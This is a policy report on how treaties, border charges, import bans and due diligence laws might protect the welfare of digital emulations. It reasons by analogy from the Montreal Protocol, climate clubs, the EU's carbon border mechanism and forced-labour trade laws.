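Barrett calls the conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favourable". Ozone depletion harms every country, chiefly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals responsible cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements.

It is unclear what could cheaply replace unprotected emulation labour. Hanson's slow retirement might qualify, because it adds little to hardware costs, but a guarantee of sixteen hours' rest a day would not. Another candidate is AI that does the same work without suffering. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be practicable to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. If such minds cost no more than overworked emulations, employers would have little reason to break the treaty, but also little reason to employ emulations.

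The harm also falls on different parties. A government that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol exposed its own citizens to a thinner ozone layer, but one that lets employers overwork emulations may harm nobody it cares about, especially if it believes that emulations feel nothing. Assadi hopes that better evidence will resolve some apparent disagreements about values, perhaps including this one, but a government that profits from cheap emulations has a motive to doubt the evidence.

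A welfare treaty has an easier task than a CFC treaty in one respect. A state that cuts its CFC emissions shares the benefit with the whole world, but a state that adopts a welfare floor fully protects its own emulations even if no other state joins. It does lose business to particular competitors, which makes the problem more like a trade dispute. Barrett considers trade agreements easier to enforce because an injured party can retaliate against the one that injured it. When the United States kept its 2002 steel tariffs in breach of world trade rules, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a US presidential election. The United States withdrew its tariffs before the European ones took effect.

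Retaliation requires evidence of a breach. Steel tariffs are public, and scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere and have detected apparent violations that way. A computer in which a million copies of a digital mind work without rest produces no comparable evidence that outsiders can detect, so a welfare treaty would need inspectors with access to privately owned machines.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would also be harder to copy. The protocol distinguishes three kinds of import, and each has a rough counterpart in an emulation economy.

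| Import from a non-member | Treatment under the Montreal Protocol | Counterpart for emulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | Banned | The file of an emulation |
| Products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators | Banned | A robot with an emulation running inside it |
| Products made with CFCs but not containing them | Not banned | A contract drafted by an emulation |

The Montreal Protocol required its members to consider banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 they concluded, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, that this was "not feasible" at that stage. Barrett observes that the ban turned out to be unnecessary. A treaty protecting the welfare of emulations would probably need a similar ban, since most of what emulations sell would show no trace of how they were treated. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they couldn't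 tell from a contract whether the emulation that wrote it had been given time off.

Payments to reluctant states could backfire, as Barrett describes happening under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories that made a refrigerant gas also produced a potent greenhouse gas as a by-product, and they could earn credits for destroying it. By one estimate he cites, the credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant, which gave the factories a reason to make more of it. A fund that paid lax states a fixed sum for every emulation they brought up to the floor would likewise give them a reason to make more emulations, and a state can copy emulations much faster than a company can build factories. The fund would need to limit how many emulations it covered, just as an income guarantee would.

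These differences make the Montreal Protocol weak evidence that a welfare treaty would hold. But it shows that nearly every state can accept a costly obligation without a world government, and that a well-designed treaty can change a reluctant state's incentives. A welfare treaty would have the best chance if the welfare floor were inexpensive to meet, members could inspect one another's computers, and the main emulation economies joined before any of them was far ahead.

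### When the treaty becomes a singleton

The Montreal Protocol is not a singleton. Its administrators could not stop a rival power from arising, and it gives nobody control over its members' taxes or territory. For the same reasons, a welfare treaty that relied on payments and trade bans would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

Assadi distinguishes coordination from world government by whether global institutions can themselves use force to carry out their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons, but it cannot send troops. He admits the line can blur, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, which loosely united the states from 1781 to 1789.

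Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires control over major features of the domain as well as force. A treaty would have the necessary force if its enforcers could overcome any member that tried to leave or to arm against them. Permanent treaty bots that commanded enough weapons might be able to do this.

To maintain the floor, the enforcers would have to limit copying and inspect every computer able to run an emulation. If most people and most work were digital, that would give them power over the size of the population and much of the economy. Even if they used this power only to maintain the floor, they would probably count as a singleton, just as Bostrom's almost unnoticed machine does.

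A welfare treaty remains an alternative to a singleton only while its members can leave. But a member is most likely to leave when it expects to gain a large lead by doing so, which is when the others most need it to stay. If the others cannot remove the incentive to leave, they must either accept the risk or give the enforcers enough power to stop it from leaving, and the second choice creates a singleton.

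## Clubs and border charges as tools of a coalition

A state that is free to leave a welfare treaty may still stay if leaving would cost more than it saved. A coalition of protecting states could create that cost by taxing imports from lax states. If enough of the world's customers lived inside the coalition, a lax state would do better to adopt the welfare floor than to pay the tax. The coalition would need no authority over outsiders, and it could tolerate a few that never joined as long as they could not undercut its own producers.

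Such a tax might persuade outsiders to join, or it might only protect the coalition's producers from outside competition. Economists and officials have worked on both aims in climate policy, where a country that limits emissions can lose business to countries that don't. This report applies their results to a welfare floor for digital minds by analogy, which none of them has done.

### Why voluntary climate treaties unravel

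In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculates the carbon price a country would set if it cared only about its own income. A country's share of the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is roughly its share of world output, so the price it would set covers only that share of the damage. If there were ten equal countries and each tonne did $25 of damage worldwide, each country would set a price of $2.50, a tenth of the price that would be best for all of them together. Using the actual sizes of economies, Nordhaus estimates that the average price would be about 12 per cent of the best price.

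If two of the ten countries agree to count each other's losses as well as their own, both set a carbon price of $5 and both gain. With all ten in the treaty, the price would be $25. But a country that left could go back to $2.50 while the other nine still charged $22.50, and it would still get nearly all the benefit of their cuts. In Nordhaus's simple model, only groups of two or three countries are stable. The ten would end up as five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the best price.

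A voluntary welfare treaty could unravel, because a state with lax rules gains the customers that stricter states lose. That gain is probably largest for the last state outside the treaty, which has no other lax states to share those customers with.

### What a tariff on outsiders changes

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each import, because its purpose is to make staying outside expensive. Members also have a reason to impose the tariff. Many sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but a small tariff can benefit that country at the expense of foreign sellers.

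He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out. If it joins, it loses $1.2 billion, because it spends $11.9 billion on cutting emissions and avoids only $10.7 billion of damage. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out. If it joins, it gains $35.5 billion, because it can levy the tariff on the countries still outside.

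Most of this difference comes from taxing other countries, a benefit that would disappear if every country joined. Even without that benefit, the United States would lose $1.2 billion inside the club, compared with $8.6 billion outside it.

Nordhaus's full model divides the world into 15 regions, with 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. Each region joins the club or stays out, depending on which gives it the higher income. The program starts with a set of members, picks groups of regions at random, and lets each group change its membership if every region in it gains. It stops when it finds no group that would gain by changing. Nordhaus ran it for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

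| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, unstable |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, unstable |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

He also ran the model without a tariff, starting from a coalition of the original Kyoto Protocol members that had binding limits. In every run, the coalition collapsed until each region did only what it would have done alone.

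The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the higher price makes membership more expensive without making the tariff more costly for outsiders. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff, and a small club buys too little from them for it to hurt much. At mid-range tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower when the club requires $100 than when it requires $50.

A welfare club would face the same limit. Suppose a lax state sells a fifth of its output to the coalition, which puts a 5 per cent tariff on it. Even if the state's exporters absorbed the whole tariff, the loss would be only about 1 per cent of its output. A government that considered only these costs would adopt a welfare floor only if it cost less than the tariff. A modest floor might therefore attract more members and protect more emulations than a generous one. The threat would also weaken if the lax state came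 to depend less on the coalition's customers.

In Nordhaus's model, the regions with the most to give up joined least often. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the cases with a tariff and the European Union in 83 per cent, but South Africa, which has a carbon-intensive economy, joined in only 45 per cent. States that relied heavily on cheap emulations would presumably be the slowest to join a welfare club, and many of the emulations that need protection would live there.

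Nordhaus makes the generous assumptions that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments have already amended trade law to allow the tariff. He also rules out payments between members, like those that helped the Montreal Protocol, because they can destabilise a club. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can vote for a new split that gives them 110 each and the third 80. Whatever the split, two countries can always gain by voting for a different one.

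He presents the results as an extended example and warns that the approach could endanger open trade. He says it "should not be used for every worthy initiative". Governments that doubt whether emulations feel anything would probably say that this warning applies to a welfare floor.

### The European Union's border charge

Nordhaus considered a different levy, a duty on the carbon emitted in making each import, but rejected it as complicated and unlikely to bring countries into a treaty. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

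The European Union has built a levy of this kind anyway, mainly to stop "carbon leakage", the movement of production to countries with looser climate rules. According to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the mechanism has applied in its definitive form since 1 January 2026 and covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The CBAM charges for goods according to how producers made them, although the Montreal Protocol's members judged a ban on goods made with CFCs unworkable.

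The legal duty falls on the importer, as Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* explains, although much of the data has to come from the foreign producer. The importer declares the emissions and hands over matching certificates. Their price follows that of the permits EU producers buy for their own emissions. The Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates* lists the certificate price as €75.36 a tonne for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second.

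Nobody has yet bought a CBAM certificate, because sales start in February 2027. The first deadline for surrendering certificates is 30 September 2027 (Delsuax 2026, *The CBAM Definitive Phase*). The levy will reach full strength only in 2034, according to the European Commission's *Start of the definitive period of the CBAM in the EU*.

An importer can report a plant's actual emissions or use an official default. If the importer reports actual emissions, an independent verifier must visit the plant in the first year and at least every two years after that, according to the National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The defaults fill 2,400 pages, with a value for each product and country. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* explains that each default is the exporting country's average plus a mark-up. If a country has no reliable data,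 the Commission uses the average of the ten exporters with the highest emissions.

The free choice between actual and default values is one of several simplifications that the EU adopted in 2025. Another exempts anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of the covered metals, cement and fertilisers. Supporters claim that this exempts 90 per cent of importers, and the EU set the threshold so that the rules would still cover at least 99 per cent of the emissions.

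Importers can also deduct carbon prices that the producer has paid abroad. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those the Commission recognises. A scheme must apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports, and only the amount paid after rebates counts. This gives a foreign government a reason to price carbon itself, since it can then keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU.

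Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued rules for emissions trading in August 2026. The Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, in *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), describes both as part of Turkey's response to the EU's policies, though Turkey also has its own net-zero target. Iceland and Norway will apply the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) at their borders from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. Delsuax reports that other trading partners regard the CBAM as protectionism and might retaliate.

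It is too early to tell whether the charge has reduced emissions or kept factories in Europe. The early figures in SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026) cover only applications and imports. More than 12,000 firms applied for authorisation in the first week of January, and about 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods, nearly all iron and steel, arrived in the first six days. Turkey's new rules are better evidence of the charge's influence, since they came before any importer had paid it, but they do not show how much the charge contributed.

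### A border charge for emulated labour

A coalition could copy this design by charging importers for the money a lax producer saved on its emulations. Take a product that costs a lax producer 100 to make, of which 60 goes on emulated labour. If the floor would raise the cost of that labour by 20 per cent, a producer inside the coalition pays 72 for the same labour and 112 in total. The border charge is the difference, 12, or 12 per cent of the lax producer's cost. In general,

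border charge as a share of cost = labour's share of cost × the rise in labour cost that the floor would cause

If the lax state already enforced a weaker standard that raised labour costs by 8 per cent, the coalition could deduct that increase, as the EU deducts foreign carbon prices. The charge would then be 60 per cent of the remaining 12 points, or 7.2 per cent.

The size of the charge depends heavily on what the floor requires. If hardware is the whole cost of emulated labour, a floor that requires slow retirement raises that cost by about 13 per cent, and the charge is about 8 per cent. A floor that requires sixteen hours of rest a day triples the hardware cost and raises the charge to 120 per cent, which would give importers far more to gain from evasion.

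Default values could ease the problem of inspection. If a lax state keeps inspectors out, the coalition can assume that a producer's emulations get no protection and charge accordingly, unless the producer proves otherwise. A firm that treated its emulations well would then have a reason to invite inspectors in.

This works only if the default charge is high enough. Suppose the coalition sets it at 12 because the average lax producer saves 20 per cent on labour. A firm whose labour would cost 50 per cent more under the floor ought to pay 30, but it will choose the default, pay 12 and keep an advantage of 18. The EU's mark-ups reduce this problem. For countries without reliable data, the EU bases the default on the worst exporters, which would work better against secretive lax states than a national average.

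A lax government would find the welfare floor less attractive than Turkey's government finds carbon pricing. A carbon tax raises revenue for the government, whereas the money spent on a welfare floor goes to extra hardware and idle time. Adopting the floor would free the country's exporters from the border charge, but they would spend the same amount on their emulations instead and lose their cost advantage in every other market.

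The coalition's own customers would pay 112 for something they could have had for 100, whether they bought it at home or abroad. Farmers have already put pressure on policymakers over fertiliser prices, and Delsuax reports that some policymakers want to suspend the CBAM for fertiliser. Emulated labour might be a large part of the cost of almost everything, so demands for exemptions could be much broader.

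### Third markets and reshuffled workers

The charge protects the coalition's producers only at home. In a third country that has no border charge, the coalition's product still costs 112 and the lax state's costs 100. According to SteelOrbis' *German steelmakers welcome CBAM extension but call for swift solution*, the German steel federation wants relief for exports because its members face a similar handicap, bearing carbon costs abroad that their competitors do not. The federation is an interested party, but the price gap in the example supports its argument.

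The coalition could refund 12 on each unit sold outside it. Refunding a steelmaker's carbon costs gives it less reason to cut emissions, but a welfare floor is a legal minimum, so an exporter that received the refund would still have to meet it. The drawback is the cost, which would be a little over 1 per cent of the coalition's output if such exports made up a tenth of that output. Revenue from the border charge would cover some of the cost.

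Lax producers can also avoid the charge without treating any emulations better. The steel federation describes "resource shuffling", in which foreign steelmakers send the EU the low-emission steel they already make and sell the dirtier steel elsewhere. Suppose a lax firm runs 100,000 emulations, of which 30,000 already work under conditions that meet the floor. If the coalition buys the work of 30,000 emulations, the firm can use those, pay no charge, and change nothing for the other 70,000. If the coalition buys the work of 50,000, the firm must improve conditions for another 20,000 or pay the charge on their work. The charge therefore does more good when the coalition is a large part of the market.

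Reshuffling would be easier with emulations than with steel. A steel mill is fixed in place and produces physical goods, but a firm can move a contract between computers instantly. An inspector might watch a certified computer centre all year without knowing whether the contracts it sent out were written there or only passed through.

The coalition could instead charge each firm according to its average. The firm with 30,000 protected emulations out of 100,000 would pay 70 per cent of the full charge, or 8.4, on everything it sold to the coalition. But it could split into a protected company and an unprotected one. A national average would prevent this, but no single firm could reduce its charge much by treating its own emulations better. Nordhaus's uniform tariff punishes good employers in lax states along with bad ones, but no firm can escape it by reshuffling.

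### Work that arrives as data

Most work done by emulations would cross borders as data. From 1998 until recently, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that agreement regularly. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* describes it as covering cloud services and other data-based services, which would include much of what emulations sold.

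The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a conference of trade ministers in Cameroon failed to renew it (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). The US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (USTR, 2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. According to Down To Earth, Brazil would have accepted an extension of about two years, but the United States refused one that short. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (July 2026) states that no multilateral commitment now prevents such duties.

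Some states are still trying to rule out customs duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce, whose negotiators concluded it in 2024, prohibits these duties, and Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that a group of countries has decided to go ahead with it. Canada is among those seeking to bring it into force through interim arrangements, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*. If a state that protects digital minds joined the agreement, it might have to renegotiate the terms before it could tax emulated work at the border. Other trade rules could also prevent such a tax, unless an exception such as the one for public morals applied.

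Even if the charge were legal, the coalition would still have to detect the imports. Customs officers can hold a shipment of steel at the port until the importer produces the right papers, but they can't hold a contract sent by email. The coalition would have to collect the charge from the client, by requiring firms to declare what they paid for work done by emulations abroad. Auditors could compare the declarations with invoices and bank records. A multinational could avoid the charge by running emulations in its own foreign subsidiary and sending the results to head office without an invoice.

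Small buyers would be harder to track. The EU can ignore most steel importers because the few large ones account for nearly all the emissions, whereas millions of households might buy emulated services directly. The EU is already closing a similar gap for goods. Under a provisional deal of 1 December 2026, online sellers would have to surrender certificates for every sale of covered goods from July 2028, whatever its value. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* explains that this should stop sellers from splitting large deliveries into small ones. A lax state that refused to help collect the charge would be less cooperative than an online shop, which could lose its European customers.

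Ordinary imports can also contain work done by emulations, such as a car's design. From January 2028, the same deal would extend the CBAM to 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium, raising the annual value of the imports it covers from €111 billion to €265 billion. The Council and Parliament must still formally adopt the deal (Shah and Meijer 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*).

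A product qualifies only if its carbon costs are at least 5 per cent of its total cost. If a coalition used the same threshold for emulated labour, the product in the worked example would qualify at 12 per cent. A car would not qualify if emulated labour made up a tenth of its total cost, because the floor would add only 2 per cent to that cost.

A coalition that could not trace emulated work could still put Nordhaus's uniform tariff on the lax state's other exports. This would give the coalition some leverage over a state with a broad export trade, but little over one that sold almost nothing except emulated work.

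## Import bans and due diligence laws as tools of a coalition

A coalition could refuse to buy emulated work from a lax state instead of taxing it. Several governments already ban imports of goods made by mistreated workers, and a European law requires large companies to check how their suppliers treat workers. Legislators wrote these laws for human beings, and mostly for physical goods, so a coalition would have to amend them to cover emulations.

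### The American ban on forced-labour goods

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports of goods produced wholly or partly by forced labour. It defines forced labour as work that a person has not volunteered to do and that is exacted "under the menace of any penalty". The wording follows a convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations agency for work.

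The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026) explains how enforcement works. Anyone who suspects that forced labour produced a class of goods can report it to the customs agency. If the evidence "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labour, the agency's commissioner orders officers to hold the goods. The importer then has three months to show that it made every reasonable effort to find out who produced the goods and how. It can instead ship them to another country. If it does neither, the agency may destroy them. Officers can seize goods only when the evidence is conclusive.

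For most of its history the ban did very little. Congress passed it largely to protect American workers from foreign competition. It exempted goods made with forced labour if domestic producers could not supply enough of them, so that consumers would not go without coffee, tea or rubber. As manufacturing moved abroad, importers found the exemption easier to use, and between 2000 and 2015 the agency stopped no products. Congress removed the exemption in 2015. Since then the agency has blocked more products than in the previous 85 years, and in January 2026 it was enforcing 55 provisional orders and 8 conclusive findings.

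A coalition would probably face pressure to include a similar exemption. If copying made emulated work very cheap, customers would soon want far more of it than protected emulations could supply at that price, and the exemption could cover most of what the ban was meant to stop.

### Presuming that a region's goods are tainted

Investigating one producer at a time works badly when forced labour is common across a whole region. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021, therefore reverses the burden of proof for goods from Xinjiang, the region of western China where the United States accuses the authorities of forcing Uyghurs and other minorities to work. Since 21 June 2022, customs officers have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour. They presume the same of goods from listed companies, wherever the factories are. The list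 grew from 20 names to 144 by August 2025, according to USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025).

An importer can get a detained shipment released by showing that the act does not apply, which means tracing the inputs to places outside Xinjiang and companies not on the list. Otherwise it must accept that the act applies and ask for an exception, which requires "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods involved no forced labour. Tracing is usually easier, because invoices and shipping records exist outside the region, whereas workers inside it can't safely tell an auditor about forced labour.

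RTTNews, citing official figures from August 2025, reports that the agency had stopped more than 16,700 shipments, worth almost $3.7 billion, and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them, worth almost $900 million. It presents these as totals for that year, but they almost certainly go back to 2022, since the Congressional Research Service puts the total value of detentions up to March 2026 at only $3.9 billion. On these figures, the agency had turned away about 60 per cent of the shipments but only about a quarter of the value, and had released the rest or not yet decided. Importers with more money at stake may have kept better records, or their goods may more often have been clean.

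The number of detained shipments had more than doubled to about 42,000 by March 2026, probably mostly because U.S. Customs and Border Protection now counts each import transaction separately. The value of detained shipments fell from roughly $100 million a month before August 2025 to about $30 million a month afterwards. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) also describes the past year's detentions as subdued, although the agency issued three new orders under Section 307 in June 2026.

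### Detentions and working conditions

Detentions of shipments might have slowed because importers stopped buying from Xinjiang, because they got better at hiding it, or because officers checked less. The totals don't show which explanation is right or whether anyone in Xinjiang is better off. Researchers would have to compare Xinjiang's exports and working conditions with those of similar regions, before and after June 2022. They could use trade records for exports, but for working conditions they would need honest answers from workers.

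Rerouting is possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that manufacturers in China and neighbouring countries use materials from Xinjiang in a range of finished goods. An American importer may therefore buy a product with a Xinjiang component from a third country. A factory that loses its American customers may also find others.

A case from Malaysia is more encouraging. In July 2020 US customs began holding rubber gloves made by subsidiaries of Top Glove, one of the world's largest producers, because of how the company treated its migrant workers. Top Glove paid the workers more than $30 million in compensation and improved their living conditions, and in September 2021 the agency let its gloves in again. One case can't show how often this happens, but Top Glove controlled its workers' conditions and could improve them to regain its customers, which a factory can't do if its government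 decides who works there.

A lax state doesn't necessarily force anyone to work, so many of its employers would be in Top Glove's position and could treat emulations better if they chose to. An order against a single firm gives that firm a reason to improve, but a presumption against the whole jurisdiction gives firms that reason only if they can prove they have improved.

### The European Union's two laws

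The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Forced Labour Regulation, will apply from 14 December 2027. It prohibits companies from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, products made with forced labour. Unlike Section 307, it covers goods made in the EU as well as imports. It sets no minimum share of forced labour, so using it at one stage of production is enough for a product to be banned. A company that loses a case must withdraw the product. To get the decision lifted, it must show that it has ended forced labour in that product's supply chain, and merely changing suppliers isn't enough.

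The authorities have to prove their case. But if a company or a foreign government refuses to provide information without good reason, the authorities can decide on the other evidence they have. A lax state would therefore not protect its exporters by keeping inspectors out, although the authorities would still need some evidence against those exporters.

The European Commission's database of high-risk products and regions was due on 14 June 2026 but had not appeared by July, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026).

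The regulation covers only products, which is its largest gap for emulated work. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude services, even those connected with selling a product, such as transport and warehousing. The law would therefore not cover a coerced emulation's work drafting contracts, but it might cover a car if the emulation controlled a machine in the factory that made it.

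The EU's other law, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does cover services. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains, and to act on what they find. A company must first try to prevent or end the abuse, for instance by getting contractual promises from the supplier and checking that it keeps them. Suspending the supplier is a last resort, and the company need not do so if it can reasonably expect suspension to cause clearly worse harm than the abuse.

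The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026. It now covers EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies only if their turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre estimates that the changes removed 70 per cent of the companies previously covered, and cites a count of 2,907 remaining. According to the European Parliament, member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply by July 2029. JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* adds that the amendments cap fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and leave victims' claims for compensation mainly to national law.

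The employee threshold would be easy to avoid in an economy of emulations. A European company with 200 human staff and a million emulations would be exempt unless the law counted emulations as employees. Turnover is a better test of size because it doesn't depend on who counts as a worker.

### Public morals and prison labour

A government that bans imports from another WTO member may have to defend the ban under WTO rules. The WTO's agreement on goods allows exceptions for measures "relating to the products of prison labour" and measures necessary to protect public morals. The prison exception is narrow and may or may not cover forced labour outside prisons, so a coalition would have to rely mainly on the public morals exception. Two disputes about animals help explain that exception.

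In *US–Shrimp*, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles from drowning in nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that the United States could restrict trade to conserve turtles, under an exception for exhaustible natural resources rather than the one for public morals. But it ruled against the way the ban was applied. The United States had demanded that other governments adopt essentially the American rules, and had excluded shrimp even from boats that used the approved equipment if their governments had not been certified. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the ones that complained.

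The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes and made more effort to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. On this reasoning, a coalition should let lax states protect emulations by different methods and should offer to negotiate with all of them. It would also be safer to admit work from a firm that met the minimum standard, even if its state did not enforce one.

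*EC–Seal Products* is closer to the case of emulations. The EU had banned most seal products because its public objected to the suffering caused by seal hunting, and Canada and Norway challenged the ban. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The exception can therefore cover nonhuman suffering, which would help a coalition whose trading partners did not regard emulations as people. The EU still lost on one point, because its exemption for Inuit and other indigenous hunts in practice favoured Greenland over Canada. A coalition that exempted friendly countries from its ban could lose for the same reason.

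Neither ruling settled whether a state may protect beings with no connection to its own territory. The turtles migrated through American waters, and some seal hunting took place inside the EU, whereas an emulation in a state with lax rules might never leave one data centre. The coalition's best answer would be that its laws address the moral concerns of its own citizens, who do not want to buy anything produced through mistreatment.

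Work delivered as data might fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which has an exception for public morals but none for prison labour. The WTO's rules also constrain governments less than they did before December 2019, when its Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a lower panel can now often prevent a final ruling by appealing.

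### A presumption against computing services

To use any of these laws, a coalition would first have to treat emulations as persons whom an employer can wrong. The other changes needed differ from law to law.

| Law | Who has to produce the evidence | Further changes needed for emulated work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 307 | The agency first, then the importer | Add services |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | The importer | Add services and name a lax jurisdiction |
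| Forced Labour Regulation | The authorities | Add services |
| Due diligence directive | The company, about its own suppliers | Count emulations as employees or drop the employee threshold |

The American act would be the strongest model for a coalition that couldn't inspect a lax state's computers. Under a similar law, if a computer in a listed jurisdiction performed any part of a service, or a listed firm supplied it, officials might presume that emulations kept below the welfare floor did the work. No client in the coalition could then buy the service unless the supplier proved otherwise.

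As with Xinjiang, a supplier could try to prove that the work came from somewhere else. Some processors can cryptographically sign a statement of which program they are running, and a client can check the signature remotely. Response times can also help to locate a machine. If it answers a signal within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light could not travel further and back in that time. But both tests only cover the machine that replies, which might be passing on contracts drafted in the listed jurisdiction.

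Auditors could look for this by comparing a supplier's sales with its computing capacity. If its certified machines can run 1,000 hours of emulated work a month and it sells contracts that should take 5,000, some of the work is probably being done elsewhere. The supplier might instead have better software, so the comparison would work best for tasks whose normal running time is well known.

A supplier inside the listed jurisdiction would instead have to prove that it treated its emulations well. Sidley's *EU Forced Labor Regulation Moves Toward Implementation* explains that the Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary audits as credible where a state itself imposes forced labour, because workers cannot speak freely and auditors cannot go where they like. An employer of emulations could deceive an auditor more thoroughly, by pausing the overworked copies during the visit and presenting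 rested ones, or by restoring a worker from a copy saved before anyone threatened it.

Hardware that the employer could not tamper with might record all the hours each emulation ran and had off, more completely than any factory timesheet. These records could establish running time and rest even if nobody could trust what emulations said in interviews. They would be much weaker evidence about threats or cruelty. A minimum standard that specified measurable hours would therefore be easier to enforce from outside than one that required decent treatment in general.

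### Work that nobody forces

Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to make a copy, and the copy agrees to work for little more than its running cost. Nobody has threatened either of them, so the copy's work isn't forced labour under the ILO definition, even if its pay leaves no time for anything else. A coalition that only added emulations to Section 307 would block imports produced by stolen and enslaved copies but admit most of the work that keeps wages at subsistence. That would be true even if all consent were genuine, and employers might also manufacture consent by choosing to copy people who will agree.

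An emulation that will be deleted if it stops working is arguably working under threat. The preamble to the EU's regulation gives this view some support, since it lists the loss of rights or benefits as a possible penalty when someone exploits a worker's vulnerability. But human workers also lose their income when they stop working, and courts do not usually call that forced labour. A court might distinguish an employer who threatens to delete a worker from one who stops paying her hardware bill, though the result for her could be the same.

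Debt raises a similar problem. The Commission tells officials to look for debt bondage and excessive working hours as signs of forced labour (Baker McKenzie 2026). Many of Hanson's copies would start life owing money for their hardware, and if they needed every hour to repay it, both signs would be present. The signs would be grounds for investigation but wouldn't prove forced labour, because a copy with an honest loan and the freedom to change employers might still count as a volunteer.

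The due diligence directive goes further than the bans. Its annex, as adopted in 2024, protects an adequate living wage and reasonable limits on working hours, whether or not anyone forced the worker to accept less. These protections would still need adapting for emulations, because an emulation's living wage would have to pay for some hours when it was running but not working.

The simplest solution would be to drop the coercion test and ban imports of any work done below the welfare floor. The coalition would then be imposing a labour standard on foreigners who had agreed to different terms, which is harder to defend to other governments than a ban on slavery.

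### Other buyers for the excluded work

A ban does little if the lax state can sell the same work to buyers outside the coalition. Suppose a lax state and a protecting state each complete 100 contracts a month, and customers in the coalition buy 80 of the 200. After a ban, the protecting state can supply all 80, and the lax state can sell its 100 elsewhere. No emulation's life improves, because the work just goes to different buyers, as with resource shuffling.

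If the coalition's customers wanted 140 contracts, the protecting state could supply only 100. Customers elsewhere would want 60, so the lax state would have to cut its price or leave capacity for 40 contracts idle. The coalition would also be 40 contracts short, but this might not last long, since the protecting state could copy more emulated lawyers within weeks. Maintaining the ban would therefore cost the coalition less than maintaining one on a metal or a crop.

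The coalition could also press the remaining buyers to adopt the ban. The United States is trying this with forced labour. Mayer Brown's *USTR Makes Forced Labor Findings in Section 301 Investigation* (2026) reports that the US trade office investigated 60 economies and found in June 2026 that none had both banned forced-labour imports and enforced the ban. In July the office put a 10 per cent tariff on most imports from those that had committed to a ban and 12.5 per cent on those that had not. According to the office, ten trading partners had agreed to such bans in trade deals, and others had recently passed them because of the investigations. The office is assessing its own policy, however, and a country can pass a ban without enforcing it.

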